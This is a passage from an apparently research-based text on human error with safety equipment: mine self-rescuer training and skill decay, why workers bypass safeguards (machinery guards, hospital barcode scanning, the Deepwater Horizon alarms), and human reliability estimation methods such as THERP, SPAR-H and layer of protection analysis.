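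The Bureau compared these miners with 177 people who had inserted the mouthpiece in training. Mouthpiece errors caused 58% of failures among the miners and 25% among the others, but the published counts imply that about a fifth of each group failed overall. The people who had practised with the mouthpiece had fewer mouthpiece failures (about 5% against 12%) but more failures of other kinds (15% against 9%). The groups also differed in equipment and time since training, so the comparison cannot show whether practising with the mouthpiece reduced total failures.

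At another mine, only 6% of miners failed to isolate their lungs, but half isolated them and then secured the set poorly. One miner explained that instructors had taught them to do the critical steps and then secure the set on the way out, so they may have been following their training exactly.

People also often don't notice when they have missed a step. In 624 earlier trials, trainees omitted 275 steps and went back to correct only 90. A wearer working from memory has nothing to alert them to an omission, so a second miner who watches for missed steps could help.

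### Repeated practice

A mine in the western United States did much better by having miners practice during work. Trainers called all 88 employees away from their jobs one at a time and had each repeat the procedure until they did it perfectly five times in a row. This took an average of 25 minutes per person, or about 37 hours in all, and did not slow production. Cheap simulators built from discarded cases worked as well as the regular training models.

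Of 31 miners retested within a week, 23 could still do the sequence perfectly. After about 90 days, their skills had declined as sharply as those of the Pittsburgh staff. The mine then added self-rescuer practice to its fire drills and escape-route walks, and proficiency stayed fairly high in later tests. Several months after training, about as many miners were proficient there as at the best eastern mine after one week. This was one well-run mine rather than a controlled experiment, and the researchers' tests gave the miners extra practice and feedback.

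A forgotten skill resembles a hidden failure in standby equipment, and the same formula gives a rough idea of how often people need to practise. If people lose proficiency at a constant rate λ, and practice every T years fully restores it, the average proportion who are proficient is:

(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The table fits λ to the Pittsburgh results.

| Time between practice sessions | Able to isolate lungs | Ready to escape |
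|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 23% |
| 3 months | 90% | 62% |
| 1 month | 97% | 84% |

The yearly figures are probably too low, because forgetting tends to slow down. At the eight eastern mines, where many miners had trained months earlier, about 79% isolated their lungs. Repeated sessions may also make a skill last longer. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) report that reviews have found that spreading practice over time often greatly helps people remember words and learn skills.

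Mental rehearsal could help people keep up their skills between training sessions. The Bureau gave eight newly trained state inspectors a Viewmaster, a toy that shows three-dimensional pictures, with a reel of the 3+3 steps to review every workday. After 90 days they did markedly better than eight inspectors without one. The result needs to be tested in a larger trial, but an important difference from the failed refresher in Pittsburgh is that these inspectors rehearsed daily rather than in a single session.

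### How quickly other skills decay

The Bureau's results are severe but fit the wider research on skills that people seldom use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Average performance fell by about 0.1 standard deviations on the day of training and by 1.4 after more than a year without use. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person would by then perform worse than about 92% of freshly trained people.

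Skill loss also depends on the type of task. In passages quoted by Econlib (2016), the meta-analysis reports a loss of 1.00 for tasks that require accuracy and 0.32 for tasks that require speed. Skill also decayed less for physical tasks than for mental ones. Putting on a self-rescuer is partly physical, but doing it successfully depends on accuracy and remembering the order of the steps. A miner who has forgotten part of the procedure may still carry out the rest quickly.

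These averages come from a limited set of studies, so they are not a sound basis for setting an exact retraining date. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, points out that earlier reviews covered few studies, most of which had short gaps between training and testing.

Resuscitation is a close comparison because it also requires people to perform rare, urgent procedures correctly. A review of health workers' skills, *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, reports that defibrillation and emergency airway skills decline between four and six months after training. But one study in the review found that anaesthetists retained 80% of the airway skills they had learned in a simulator.

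*Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* compared emergency doctors at different times after they had practised rare procedures on simulated children. Performance was 15% lower after six months, then stayed level for a long time, but by four years the doctors did no better than those without the training. This pattern does not fit a constant rate of forgetting. The doctors also did much better at six months than the miners did at three.

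Some skills last longer still. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their improvement in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year, though the estimate for errors is very uncertain. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, found that few studies were designed to measure decay and that most tested people in simulations. An organisation therefore has to measure how long its own staff retain a particular skill, since a figure from another task may be wrong by months or years.

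### What real use feels like

A miner can put on a self-rescuer correctly and then take it off because it seems broken. *Expectations vs. Experience*, by Vaught, Mallett and colleagues, describes interviews with 48 miners who had escaped from underground fires. None had worn their self-rescuer before the emergency. More than 40% had trouble putting it on, and about half of those needed help. Many were also unprepared for how hard it is to breathe through the device and for breathing to get harder with time. More than half of the 48 removed the mouthpiece or breathed around it while the air might still have been deadly.

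Kowalski-Trakofler, Vaught and Brnich, in *Expectations Training for Miners Using Self-Contained Self-Rescuers*, explain how a miner who wrongly believes a set is broken can disable it. The set's oxygen-producing chemicals heat up and resist the flow of air. A frightened miner who breathes harder forces more air through them, which increases the resistance. If the miner then takes the set off for a few minutes, the chemicals cool and harden, and the set becomes very difficult to restart.

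The normal signs can also be misleading. On the SR-100, the breathing bag did not fill until the main reaction began, 15 to 20 minutes after starting. If the starting cylinder failed, a manual start could take up to seven minutes to produce air with normal oxygen levels. A wearer who expected the bag to fill at once could easily conclude the set was faulty.

Kowalski-Trakofler and colleagues think something like this happened at Sago, where the trapped crew left much of their oxygen unused. The survivor remembered three sets as faulty from the start. Those sets had produced as much oxygen as the others, but this does not show that they worked when first tried.

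Expectations training tells people in advance how it feels to use a breathing set. NIOSH, one of the two agencies that had tested the SR-100s, based its course on interviews with 11 people, including miners and manufacturers. They described breathing resistance, heat against the chest, hot and dry air, coughing, odd tastes, uncomfortable noseclips and fogged goggles. The main rule for the wearer is that if you can breathe through the set, it is working. Practising the six steps many times on a training model that supplies no air would not teach people what to expect, because the model gives no resistance or heat.

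There is little evidence that the training changes behaviour. In an earlier experiment with 83 miners, a paper exercise about using self-rescuers in a fire improved scores on a true-or-false test, but nobody checked whether the miners would keep the mouthpiece in. NIOSH had no time to test its course on miners before mines adopted it nationwide. Training is more realistic when people breathe through a simulator, and *The Design of a Selfrescuer Simulator* (Oberholzer, Bennett and Van Rijn, 2008) describes one built in Australia for this purpose. According to the National Academies, US rules now require quarterly evacuation drills and yearly training with units that reproduce the breathing resistance and heat of a real self-rescuer.

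### "The operator erred, so train the operator"

After an accident, investigators often recommend more training for the people who used the equipment wrongly. The recommendation follows only if five things are true:

- the operator made an error;
- the error came from a lack of skill or knowledge;
- the proposed training would supply what was missing;
- the operator would still have the skill when the next emergency came;
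- no other remedy would prevent more failures for the same effort.

Sago shows that unused oxygen in a dead miner's breathing set does not by itself prove that the miner made an error. When nearly everyone makes the same error, the task is a more likely cause than the person. In the first Kentucky trial, none of the 36 trained miners was proficient, so replacing them with others would have changed little.

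Lack of skill is only one possible reason people fail to use equipment correctly. Some miners at Sago chose not to put on their self-rescuers, and practice with noseclips would not have changed that decision. But people can also overlook a lack of skill. In 1985, researchers interviewed more than 50 mine safety experts. The experts generally assumed that miners who failed to use their self-rescuers knew how but had panicked or judged badly, although nobody had measured whether the miners could use them.

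Training works on average. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations on behaviour at work, which would put the typical trained employee ahead of about 73% of untrained ones. But that average covers many kinds of training, including training for everyday tasks. The self-rescuer refreshers that involved only watching or paperwork had no measurable effect, and miners whose training skipped the mouthpiece were unprepared to insert it.

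Even good training helps only if miners still remember it in an emergency. If miners train once a year and emergencies happen at random, an emergency will come, on average, six months after a miner's last session. The Bureau found large losses of skill after three months. Retraining everyone once, with no schedule for further practice, therefore mostly protects against accidents in the next few weeks.

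Simplifying the equipment or procedure before training people leaves them with less to learn and remember. The 3+3 method made the task easier for every later trainee, whereas practice takes time every year and every new employee needs it. A better design does not always remove the need for training, since miners still had to learn 3+3.

Training is the right solution when a person must perform the task, the design is already as simple as practical, and the organisation can provide realistic practice again before the skill fades. Mine rescue teams met these conditions. The industry adopted training standards in 1921 after a series of deaths among poorly trained rescuers, and between October 1940 and July 1959 no wearer of approved breathing apparatus is known to have died in an American coal mine. The teams were also carefully selected and could check their equipment in clean air, so this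 record was not due to training alone.

An organisation also needs to test whether its training has worked. In *The ABCs of KSAs*, Hoebbel, Brnich and Ryan (2018) surveyed 895 workers at eight mines, ten years after the United States strengthened its emergency training rules. Among hourly workers, 23% were not fully confident that they could show a new miner how to put on a self-rescuer. This figure measures confidence rather than ability, and a confident miner may still forget to put on the noseclips.

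The Bureau recommended testing a random sample of miners during the year. In its 1991 report, it suggested that a mine that accepted a 10% failure rate could test 30 people and take action if more than about 23% failed. That rule avoids false alarms but misses many real problems. If 20% of the workforce could not isolate their lungs, the mine would still pass about 60% of the time.

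## Why people switch safeguards off

Bypassing a safeguard means deliberately switching it off or working around it. People sometimes bypass working safeguards that they know how to use. For example, a resident might take the battery out of a smoke alarm because cooking keeps setting it off.

A safeguard can also be out of action because people forget to restore it or maintain it poorly. The closed valves at Three Mile Island and the missing padlock at Buncefield were not bypasses, since apparently nobody meant to leave the equipment disabled. An authorised override is deliberate, but the organisation agrees to it in advance, provides some other protection and decides when it will end. For example, a supervisor might switch off a smoke detector while welders work beneath it, and post someone there with an extinguisher. The override becomes a bypass if the supervisor then leaves the detector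 off to save trouble on the next job.

### Frequent costs and rare benefits

Using a safeguard takes time or effort every time, but operators hardly ever see it prevent anything. Suppose a machine operator opens a guard 60 times a shift and waits 20 seconds each time for the machine to stop. The waiting takes 20 minutes a day, or about 73 hours over 220 working days. If reaching in without the guard would cause a serious injury once in a million times, the risk on any one day is about 1 in 17,000. That is easy to dismiss, but over a 40-year career the chance of at least one serious injury is about 41%.

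Experience does little to correct the operator's impression. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with protective devices on machinery"), describe how "nothing has happened a thousand times" turns into "nothing ever happens". But a thousand uneventful openings are weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as 3 in 1,000 per opening, 3,000 times the risk in the example. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that training should show workers the risk over a whole working life.

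Bypassing a safeguard can also benefit some people while putting others at risk. Most of the machine operators in the same study thought that bypassing safeguards benefited their company, although the operators themselves might lose a hand. Someone who turns off an AI agent's approval prompts faces the same imbalance between daily inconvenience and rare benefit.

### The German machinery survey

The often-repeated statistic that people have bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on machinery comes from a study by Apfeld and colleagues. They carried it out for Germany's industrial accident insurers, which compensate injured workers and inspect workplaces. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, presents the figure as something the study "has shown".

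The 37% is the average of 940 estimates collected in 2004. The researchers asked people what share of protective devices was bypassed, permanently or temporarily, because the insurers covered about 133,000 metalworking firms, too many to inspect for this purpose. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people on the insurers' training courses. Safety specialists employed by the plants gave a lower average, just under a third.

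The German respondents also attributed nearly a quarter of all workplace accidents to bypassed safeguards. A British analysis of 100 accident reports put the share at about 12%, according to *A survey on bypassing protective devices and guards in Poland*. The true share may differ between the two countries, but the gap is a reason to treat the German estimates as rough.

The second part of the study is better evidence about motives. Inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire, with the operator where possible, on 202 cases of bypassing that they had found or been told about. The sample probably overrepresents bypasses that are easy to see. Most of the machines were fairly new, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. Bypassing a device took an average of 12 minutes, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no specially made or purchased tool.

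About a quarter of the operators said the bypass made their work faster, and a similar share said it let them see the work better. In about 9% of cases, the job required the bypass. Among machines bypassed for automatic running or for setting up, 30% to 40% offered no safe way to do the task with the device in place. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a British study of computer-controlled machine tools, similarly reports that poor machine design was a major factor and that operators often found the guards impractical.

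Operators also rated the danger of bypass lower than the inspectors did, at an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Management tolerated bypass in nearly 60% of the cases, and in 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown how to do it.

*Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("Current figures on tampering") reports an online survey that DGUV, the insurers' present federation, ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them safety specialists, estimated that 27% of machines had a bypassed device, 17% temporarily and 10% permanently. The fall from 37% in the earlier survey may be real, and 57% of respondents believed that bypassing had become less common over ten years. But the earlier survey asked about devices in metalworking, while the later one asked about machines in many industries and recruited respondents partly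 through social media. In the later survey, the estimate for wood and metal firms alone was about 30%.

### Barcodes in hospitals

Nurses work around safeguards too, often to get medicine to a patient on time. In a barcode medication system, the nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband. The computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right, and warns the nurse if something does not match.

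For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medication, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the system, took part in a formal analysis of how it could fail, and examined a month of computer records from four of the hospitals. No single method would have been enough, because the records leave out what nurses do away from the scanner and observers can't always tell why nurses do it.

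The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Nurses left out steps, such as scanning the patient's barcode, or did them in the wrong order, such as recording a dose before the patient had swallowed it. Some also added steps of their own, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or carrying them on belt rings, so that they could scan a barcode without the patient present. Others muted the scanner's warnings to avoid disturbing patients.

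These workarounds had 31 types of cause. Wristbands got wet or chewed, batteries died, and some computer carts did not fit through the doors of patients' rooms. On some packages, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode. Pharmacies also sent two 20-milligram tablets when the system expected one 40-milligram tablet.

Nurses could also override the system by recording a dose without a matching scan and entering a reason. The table gives the figures for one month.

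| | Medications | Patient identification |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions analysed | 307,698 | 142,203 |
| Overrides with a classifiable reason | 31,772 (10.3%) | 6,035 (4.2%) |
| Most common reason | Scan failed, cause not specified (24,620) | No readable wristband (3,631) |
| Next most common | Missing or damaged barcode (5,062) | Dead battery or other equipment failure (1,334) |

Many overrides were unavoidable, such as those for missing barcodes, so these percentages are not bypass rates. When a nurse scans a copied wristband on a doorframe, the log records a correct scan, so it doesn't reveal one of the most dangerous workarounds. Nurses also reported the reasons themselves, and a nurse who had not tried very hard to scan could easily choose "scan failed".

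The system did catch mistakes. Over a later year, nurses at the four hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch warnings, nearly 4 per 1,000 scans. Even so, a nurse would do about 250 uneventful scans for each useful one. A more recent study, *I know I shouldn't but …*, describes nurses who still leave the computer in the corridor and memorise patients' details.

### The alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

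On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. Three months later, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Gas detectors still reported to the control panels, but they did not set off sirens and lights across the rig. According to Claims Journal (2010), Williams said managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms.

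WBUR's *Worker* (2010) reports that Williams had asked about the setting in 2009 and believed that a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Supervisors had told him that their orders were to leave the alarm inhibited. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, Transocean, the rig's owner, replied with statements from crew members who had heard alarms and with part of an inspection report from that April.

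Some mariners defended inhibiting alarms. *Critical Alarms*, an article on the shipping news site gCaptain, argues that inhibiting an alarm did not disable it, because two people on the bridge and others elsewhere were watching the panels around the clock. Crews also had ordinary reasons to inhibit particular detectors, such as smoke in the welding shop and steam from cabin showers, according to a later gCaptain article, *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*.

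The official findings support part of each account. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) concluded that several gas detectors were bypassed or not working, and cited Williams's testimony that inhibiting some of them was standard practice. It also found that several gas alarms reached the bridge. The crew did not sound the general alarm after two detectors had activated, although their procedures required it. Nobody shut down the engines either, though doing so might have prevented or delayed an explosion in the engine area. Transocean had given the bridge crew no training or procedure for deciding when to shut them down.

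The people on the bridge noticed the alarms but did not follow up on them, which weakens the defence that people were watching the panels.

It is less clear that the inhibited setting caused any deaths. The Coast Guard describes a general alarm that the crew had to sound by hand, whereas Williams believed it would have sounded automatically. All 11 victims were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, close to the blowout. Those on the drill floor probably already knew of the emergency, and a siren would have been more useful to people asleep in their cabins.

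The Coast Guard described a second bypass that had nothing to do with letting people sleep. The crew had disabled a system that cut off electrical power if ventilation failed and gas might enter an enclosed space. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran that way. The Coast Guard blamed Transocean for allowing such practices and concluded that the company's poor safety management had contributed to the disaster.

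### Misconduct or a poor fit with the work

One response to bypassing safeguards is to forbid and punish it. In the 2020–2022 German survey, 49% of respondents thought tougher action by management was an especially effective remedy. Koppel and colleagues instead treat workarounds as evidence that a safeguard does not suit the work. They expect little from more rules and prefer coaching to punishment.

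The German survey offers some support for enforcement. It compared workplaces where a manager knew of a bypass with those where none did. The temporary figures below are the published totals minus the permanent figures.

| | A manager had known | No manager had known |
|---|---|---|
| Machines bypassed permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Machines bypassed temporarily | 22.1% | 17.2% |
| Workplaces with an accident caused by bypass | 36.8% | 17.9% |

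If managers' attitudes explained the whole difference in bypass rates, refusing to tolerate bypass would roughly halve permanent bypass but reduce temporary bypass by only about a fifth. The real effect may be smaller, because managers may tolerate bypass where machines are hardest to use with their safeguards on.

Punishing people for bypassing a safeguard makes little sense when they can't do the job with it on. A nurse whose patient has lost a wristband can either override the scan or withhold the medicine. A mechanic looking for a fault may need to watch the machine move, and respondents linked bypassing to fault-finding more often than to any other task. Strict rules may also lead people to hide bypasses. In the earlier German study, people could quickly reverse about 90% of the bypasses, for instance before an inspection.

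Poor fit may explain why many bypasses begin, but weak supervision better explains why they last. When operators in that study had bypassed a device for a special task, they left it bypassed for automatic running in 69% of cases, even though the task that may have justified the bypass was over.

The Deepwater Horizon fits this pattern. False alarms at night create a hazard by depriving the crew of sleep, but Transocean had years to repair the detectors or find a better arrangement. Enforcement had to target the people who gave the orders. Disciplining the crew would not have helped, because Williams had reported the alarm setting and his supervisors had told him to leave it.

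### Designs that reduce bypass

Designers can reduce the incentive by making the safe way as quick as the unsafe one. A machine can have a setup mode in which the guard is open but the tool moves slowly and only while the operator holds down a switch. A light curtain, which stops the machine when a hand breaks a beam, interrupts the work less than a gate does. In the later German survey, 45% of respondents said people often or always bypassed movable guards, compared with 15% for light barriers and similar devices. But a light curtain will not stop metal that flies out of the machine, so it cannot replace every guard.

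An alarm system can also give someone time to check an alarm before it wakes everybody. In a forum thread, *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, a former crew member recalls that another rig, the Deepwater Millennium, allowed two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded, and that the crew there rarely had a reason to inhibit alarms. This is one person's memory, but the design addresses the complaint about false alarms and still sounds the general alarm if nobody responds.

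Other designs make a bypass visible. A machine's controller can detect that an operator has loaded 50 new parts without the guard switch registering an opening, and prevent the machine from starting. In the later German survey, the most popular remedy was "intelligent" safeguards, including controls that detect tampering, which 72% of respondents chose. Visibility helps only if the person who sees the bypass has the authority and the will to end it. Williams could see the inhibited setting on a computer screen, but it was left unchanged.

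A bypass can also be designed to end automatically. An operator may need a guard open for 20 minutes in an eight-hour shift, which is 4% of the time, but if the operator forgets or doesn't bother to restore the guard, it stays out of action. The simplest arrangement for a machine is to restore the guard whenever someone selects automatic running. A timer suits an inhibited alarm better, since no change of mode marks the end of the job. If the timer is too short, people will have to keep renewing the bypass, which gives them a reason to look for a permanent one.

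## Estimating how often operators fail

People have used avalanche airbags and smoke alarms in so many emergencies that researchers can count the failures. A chemical plant seldom has such a record for any one alarm, because the accident it warns of may never have happened there. Engineers therefore estimate how often operators will fail, using methods called human reliability analysis. The analyst breaks a task into steps and gives each one a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at it on one occasion. The analyst then adjusts these figures for stress, available time, training and equipment design. The methods mainly cover unintended errors, so the estimates will be too low wherever people have bypassed the safeguard.

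### From THERP to IDHEAS

Most of these methods come from the nuclear industry. Alan Swain of Sandia, an American weapons and energy laboratory, described the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1964. Swain and Guttmann (1980) developed it into a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final version appeared in 1983.

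In THERP, the analyst draws the task as a tree that branches into success and failure at each step. Suppose an operator has to close a valve after an alarm, and might misread the tank number (probability 0.003), choose the wrong valve (0.003) or fail to close it fully (0.001). All three steps must go right, so the probability of success is 0.997 × 0.997 × 0.999, or about 0.993, and the human error probability for the whole task is about 0.007. The analyst raises this estimate if conditions are poor, and lowers it if someone is likely to notice and correct the error in time.

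A full THERP analysis takes a lot of work. In 2005 Idaho National Laboratory produced a shorter method for the NRC called SPAR-H, which has two base error rates and eight factors that raise or lower them. Boring and Blackman, of the laboratory, traced most of its multipliers back to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is only weak evidence that either estimate is right.

The NRC's newest family of methods is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). IDHEAS-ECA, the version for assessing plant events, separates two kinds of failure. People may make a mistake in detecting or understanding what is happening, deciding what to do, acting, or coordinating with another team. They may also do everything correctly but too late, and the analyst estimates the probability of this by comparing the time needed with the time available. To support the method, NRC staff compiled data from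 nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, published experiments and expert judgement.

SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA also combine the effects of bad conditions differently. Suppose one condition doubles the error rate and another multiplies it by ten. SPAR-H multiplies the effects, making errors 20 times as likely, while IDHEAS-ECA generally adds the increases, making errors 11 times as likely. The NRC has since paid PNNL, a US national laboratory, to evaluate the technical basis for the IDHEAS-ECA rule.

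### A worked SPAR-H estimate

SPAR-H starts with a human error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is wrong and what to do) and 0.001 for action. It then adjusts the probability using multipliers for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and the quality of supervision and teamwork. A factor in its normal condition has a multiplier of 1.

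Suppose an operator must respond to a high-level alarm on a fuel tank. The operator is under high stress and the diagnosis is moderately complex, but everything else is normal.

| | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Moderate complexity | × 2 | × 1 |
| Six other factors, all normal | × 1 | × 1 |
| Human error probability | 0.04 | 0.002 |

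The total failure probability is 0.042, or about one failure in 24 alarms. Nearly all of it comes from diagnosis, so a clearer display would reduce it far more than a valve that is easier to turn.

Now suppose that the operator has barely enough time for the diagnosis, which has a multiplier of 10. Simple multiplication would give 0.01 × 40 = 0.4. With several bad conditions, this method can produce probabilities above 1, so SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more factors make performance worse:

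P = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

where b is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. With b at 0.01 and M at 40, the result is 0.4/1.39, or about 0.29. The analyst's judgement about one factor has made the estimate seven times as high. Two careful analysts could easily disagree about whether the time is "nominal" or "barely adequate", particularly if nobody has timed the task.

### When one person checks another

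Many organisations have a second person check important work. If the first person errs with probability 0.01 and the checker misses the error with probability 0.01, both fail with probability 0.0001, provided the failures are independent. But they may not be independent, because the checker may trust an experienced colleague, read the same faulty gauge or have learned the same wrong procedure.

THERP has five levels of dependence, meaning the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. The analyst chooses a level based on how closely the tasks are related and how near they are in time and place. In the table, p is the probability that the checker fails when the first person's error has no influence on the checker.

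| Dependence | Checker's failure probability after the first person errs | Result when p = 0.01 | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under high dependence, the checker catches only about half of the errors, and joint failure is 50 times as likely as it would be if the two people's errors were independent. Reducing the checker's own error probability, p, from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the joint failure probability only from 0.00505 to 0.005005, so a more careful checker hardly helps. Having the checker take a separate measurement before seeing the other person's answer would help more.

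All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)p, where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

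Yang and Park tried to measure *a* from the errors of students who were raising the power of a simulated reactor. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. The value of *a* is about 20% if a fifth of the people who fail one action also fail a later one that they would otherwise almost never fail. Their eight example pairs of actions gave values from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's "moderate" level.

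These values are preliminary and probably too high to apply generally. Each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. When five people have failed the first action, the lowest possible result above zero is about 20%, so the sample is too small to detect low dependence. Because the same student performed both actions, a few weak students could account for much of the pattern, and the experiment did not test how well one person checks another.

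Dependence can also be weaker than THERP implies. In a simulator experiment in Norway, seven crews missed the first opportunity to start emergency cooling, but all seven started it before the simulated reactor core was damaged. Most analysts had used a THERP-style adjustment and predicted more failures. One team put the probability of a second failure at 0.31. If that were correct, all seven crews would still succeed about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. A plausible explanation is that the plant's condition kept changing and the crews received new information and instructions after their first failure.

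### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use human error probabilities in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often a particular accident will happen. The analyst starts with the frequency of an initiating event, such as an operator's error or a broken gauge, and multiplies it by the probability of failure on demand of each safeguard, or "protection layer". The analyst then multiplies the result by the chance that the circumstances allow serious harm, for instance that leaking fuel ignites.

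The following example uses invented figures for a fuel tank that receives 100 deliveries a year.

| Event | Probability | Frequency per year after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sends a delivery to a tank without enough room | 0.01 per delivery | 1 |
| Second operator does not stop the flow after a high-level alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Automatic shut-off fails | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Fuel vapour ignites | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
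| The fire or explosion kills someone | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

This is one fatal accident in 20,000 years. If the company's target is no more than one in 100,000 years, the risk is five times too high. The company could meet its target by adding another independent safeguard that fails on no more than one demand in five.

If the person who misdirected the fuel must also respond to the alarm, THERP's formula for high dependence raises the probability that they fail to respond from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. The estimate would then rise to one fatal accident in about 3,600 years. LOPA is stricter and does not count the response as protection, so the estimate would be one in 2,000 years.

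Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) justify this rule in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* by noting that whatever caused the first error may still be present when the alarm sounds. The operator may be tired, ill, distracted or working from faulty instructions. An operator who has miscalculated the room in a tank also has a reason to dismiss the alarm as false, because they believe the fuel will fit.

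### The credit of 0.1 for an operator's response

Analysts customarily assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, partly because there is a limit on the risk reduction they may claim. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, explain that analysts may credit an ordinary control system, including its alarms and the operators who respond to them, with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten.

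The credit also has conditions. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists three requirements for a protection layer that depends on an operator:

- It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer.
- It must be able to prevent the accident by itself, which means that it covers detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it.
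- The company must have records that prove these things.

HSE would refuse credit if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor, used a valve that belonged to another protection layer, or had other demands on their time. The last condition would rule out many operators in busy control rooms.

The failure probability must also include equipment failures. If the alarm hardware and the operator each fail on one demand in ten, the layer works only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Its probability of failure on demand is then 0.19, nearly twice the usual 0.1.

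Bridges and colleagues, safety consultants, would accept a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only for fairly easy responses. The operator must have at least 15 minutes, clear instructions and feedback that the action is working, and must be able to respond without involving other people. For anything harder, they require a calculation or drills.

Their calculation, which uses an altered version of SPAR-H, suggests how hard it can be to achieve 0.1. An operator who practises a response once a year has a failure probability of about 0.02 if all other conditions are good. But the consultants consider both slight fatigue (a multiplier of 2) and procedures that are at most 75% accurate (a multiplier of 20) normal in the process industry. Together these raise the result to about 0.9. This figure is an estimate based partly on the consultants' own multipliers, not a measured failure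 rate. By their method, a typical plant would have to improve its procedures before it could claim the usual credit.

Drill results are more favourable. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills on 12 alarms at three companies, and every operator responded correctly and in time. The average response took between 2 and 7 minutes, depending on the alarm, and operators had 10 to 30 minutes to respond. If all the alarms are equally easy, then with no failures in 98 drills the true failure rate is probably below about 3%, at 95% confidence. But for an alarm with only five drills, the rate could be as high as 45%.

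The data are also older than the 2026 paper, since the consultants first reported such drills in 2010 and 2011. A supervisor or engineer started each drill by handing an operator a card that described the alarm. The results therefore show that trained operators know what to do and can do it quickly, but not how often they would miss the alarm or hesitate over a real shutdown.

### What reviewers found at British fuel depots

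After the Buncefield explosion in 2005, British fuel companies used layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much protection their tanks needed. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of these studies for the Health and Safety Laboratory, HSE's research arm. It found that companies usually assumed a 0.1 probability of failure each for the operator's response and the gauge, and took both figures from an international standard without evidence that they fitted the site.

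The companies' estimates of how often something would start to go wrong ranged from 0.0002 to 11.8 times a year. Risks differ between sites, but the highest estimate is about 50,000 times the lowest. The lowest was for 14 ethanol deliveries a year and the highest for 192 petrol deliveries, so the number of deliveries explains only a factor of about 14.

Most of the remaining gap comes from how the two companies estimated human error. To estimate how often staff would misjudge the room left in a tank, the company with the lowest total assumed that one person would measure the tank wrongly (0.001) and another would fail to catch the error (0.001). Multiplying the two gave one failure in a million deliveries. The company with the highest total used HEART, a method that starts with a typical error rate for a type of task and raises it for bad conditions. The company estimated 0.048, or one error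 in 21 deliveries. The reviewers thought this analysis was reasonable and the first company's figures were too low. The higher estimate is also easier to check, because staff at a depot where this happens nine times a year should find several cases in a few months of records.

Several companies counted the same protection more than once. One gave credit for an operator watching the delivery when it calculated the frequency of the initiating event, and may have counted the same person again as a protection layer. Another included failure of the automatic gauge among its initiating events but still took credit for the gauge's alarm. It also multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers considered neither factor acceptable in a LOPA.

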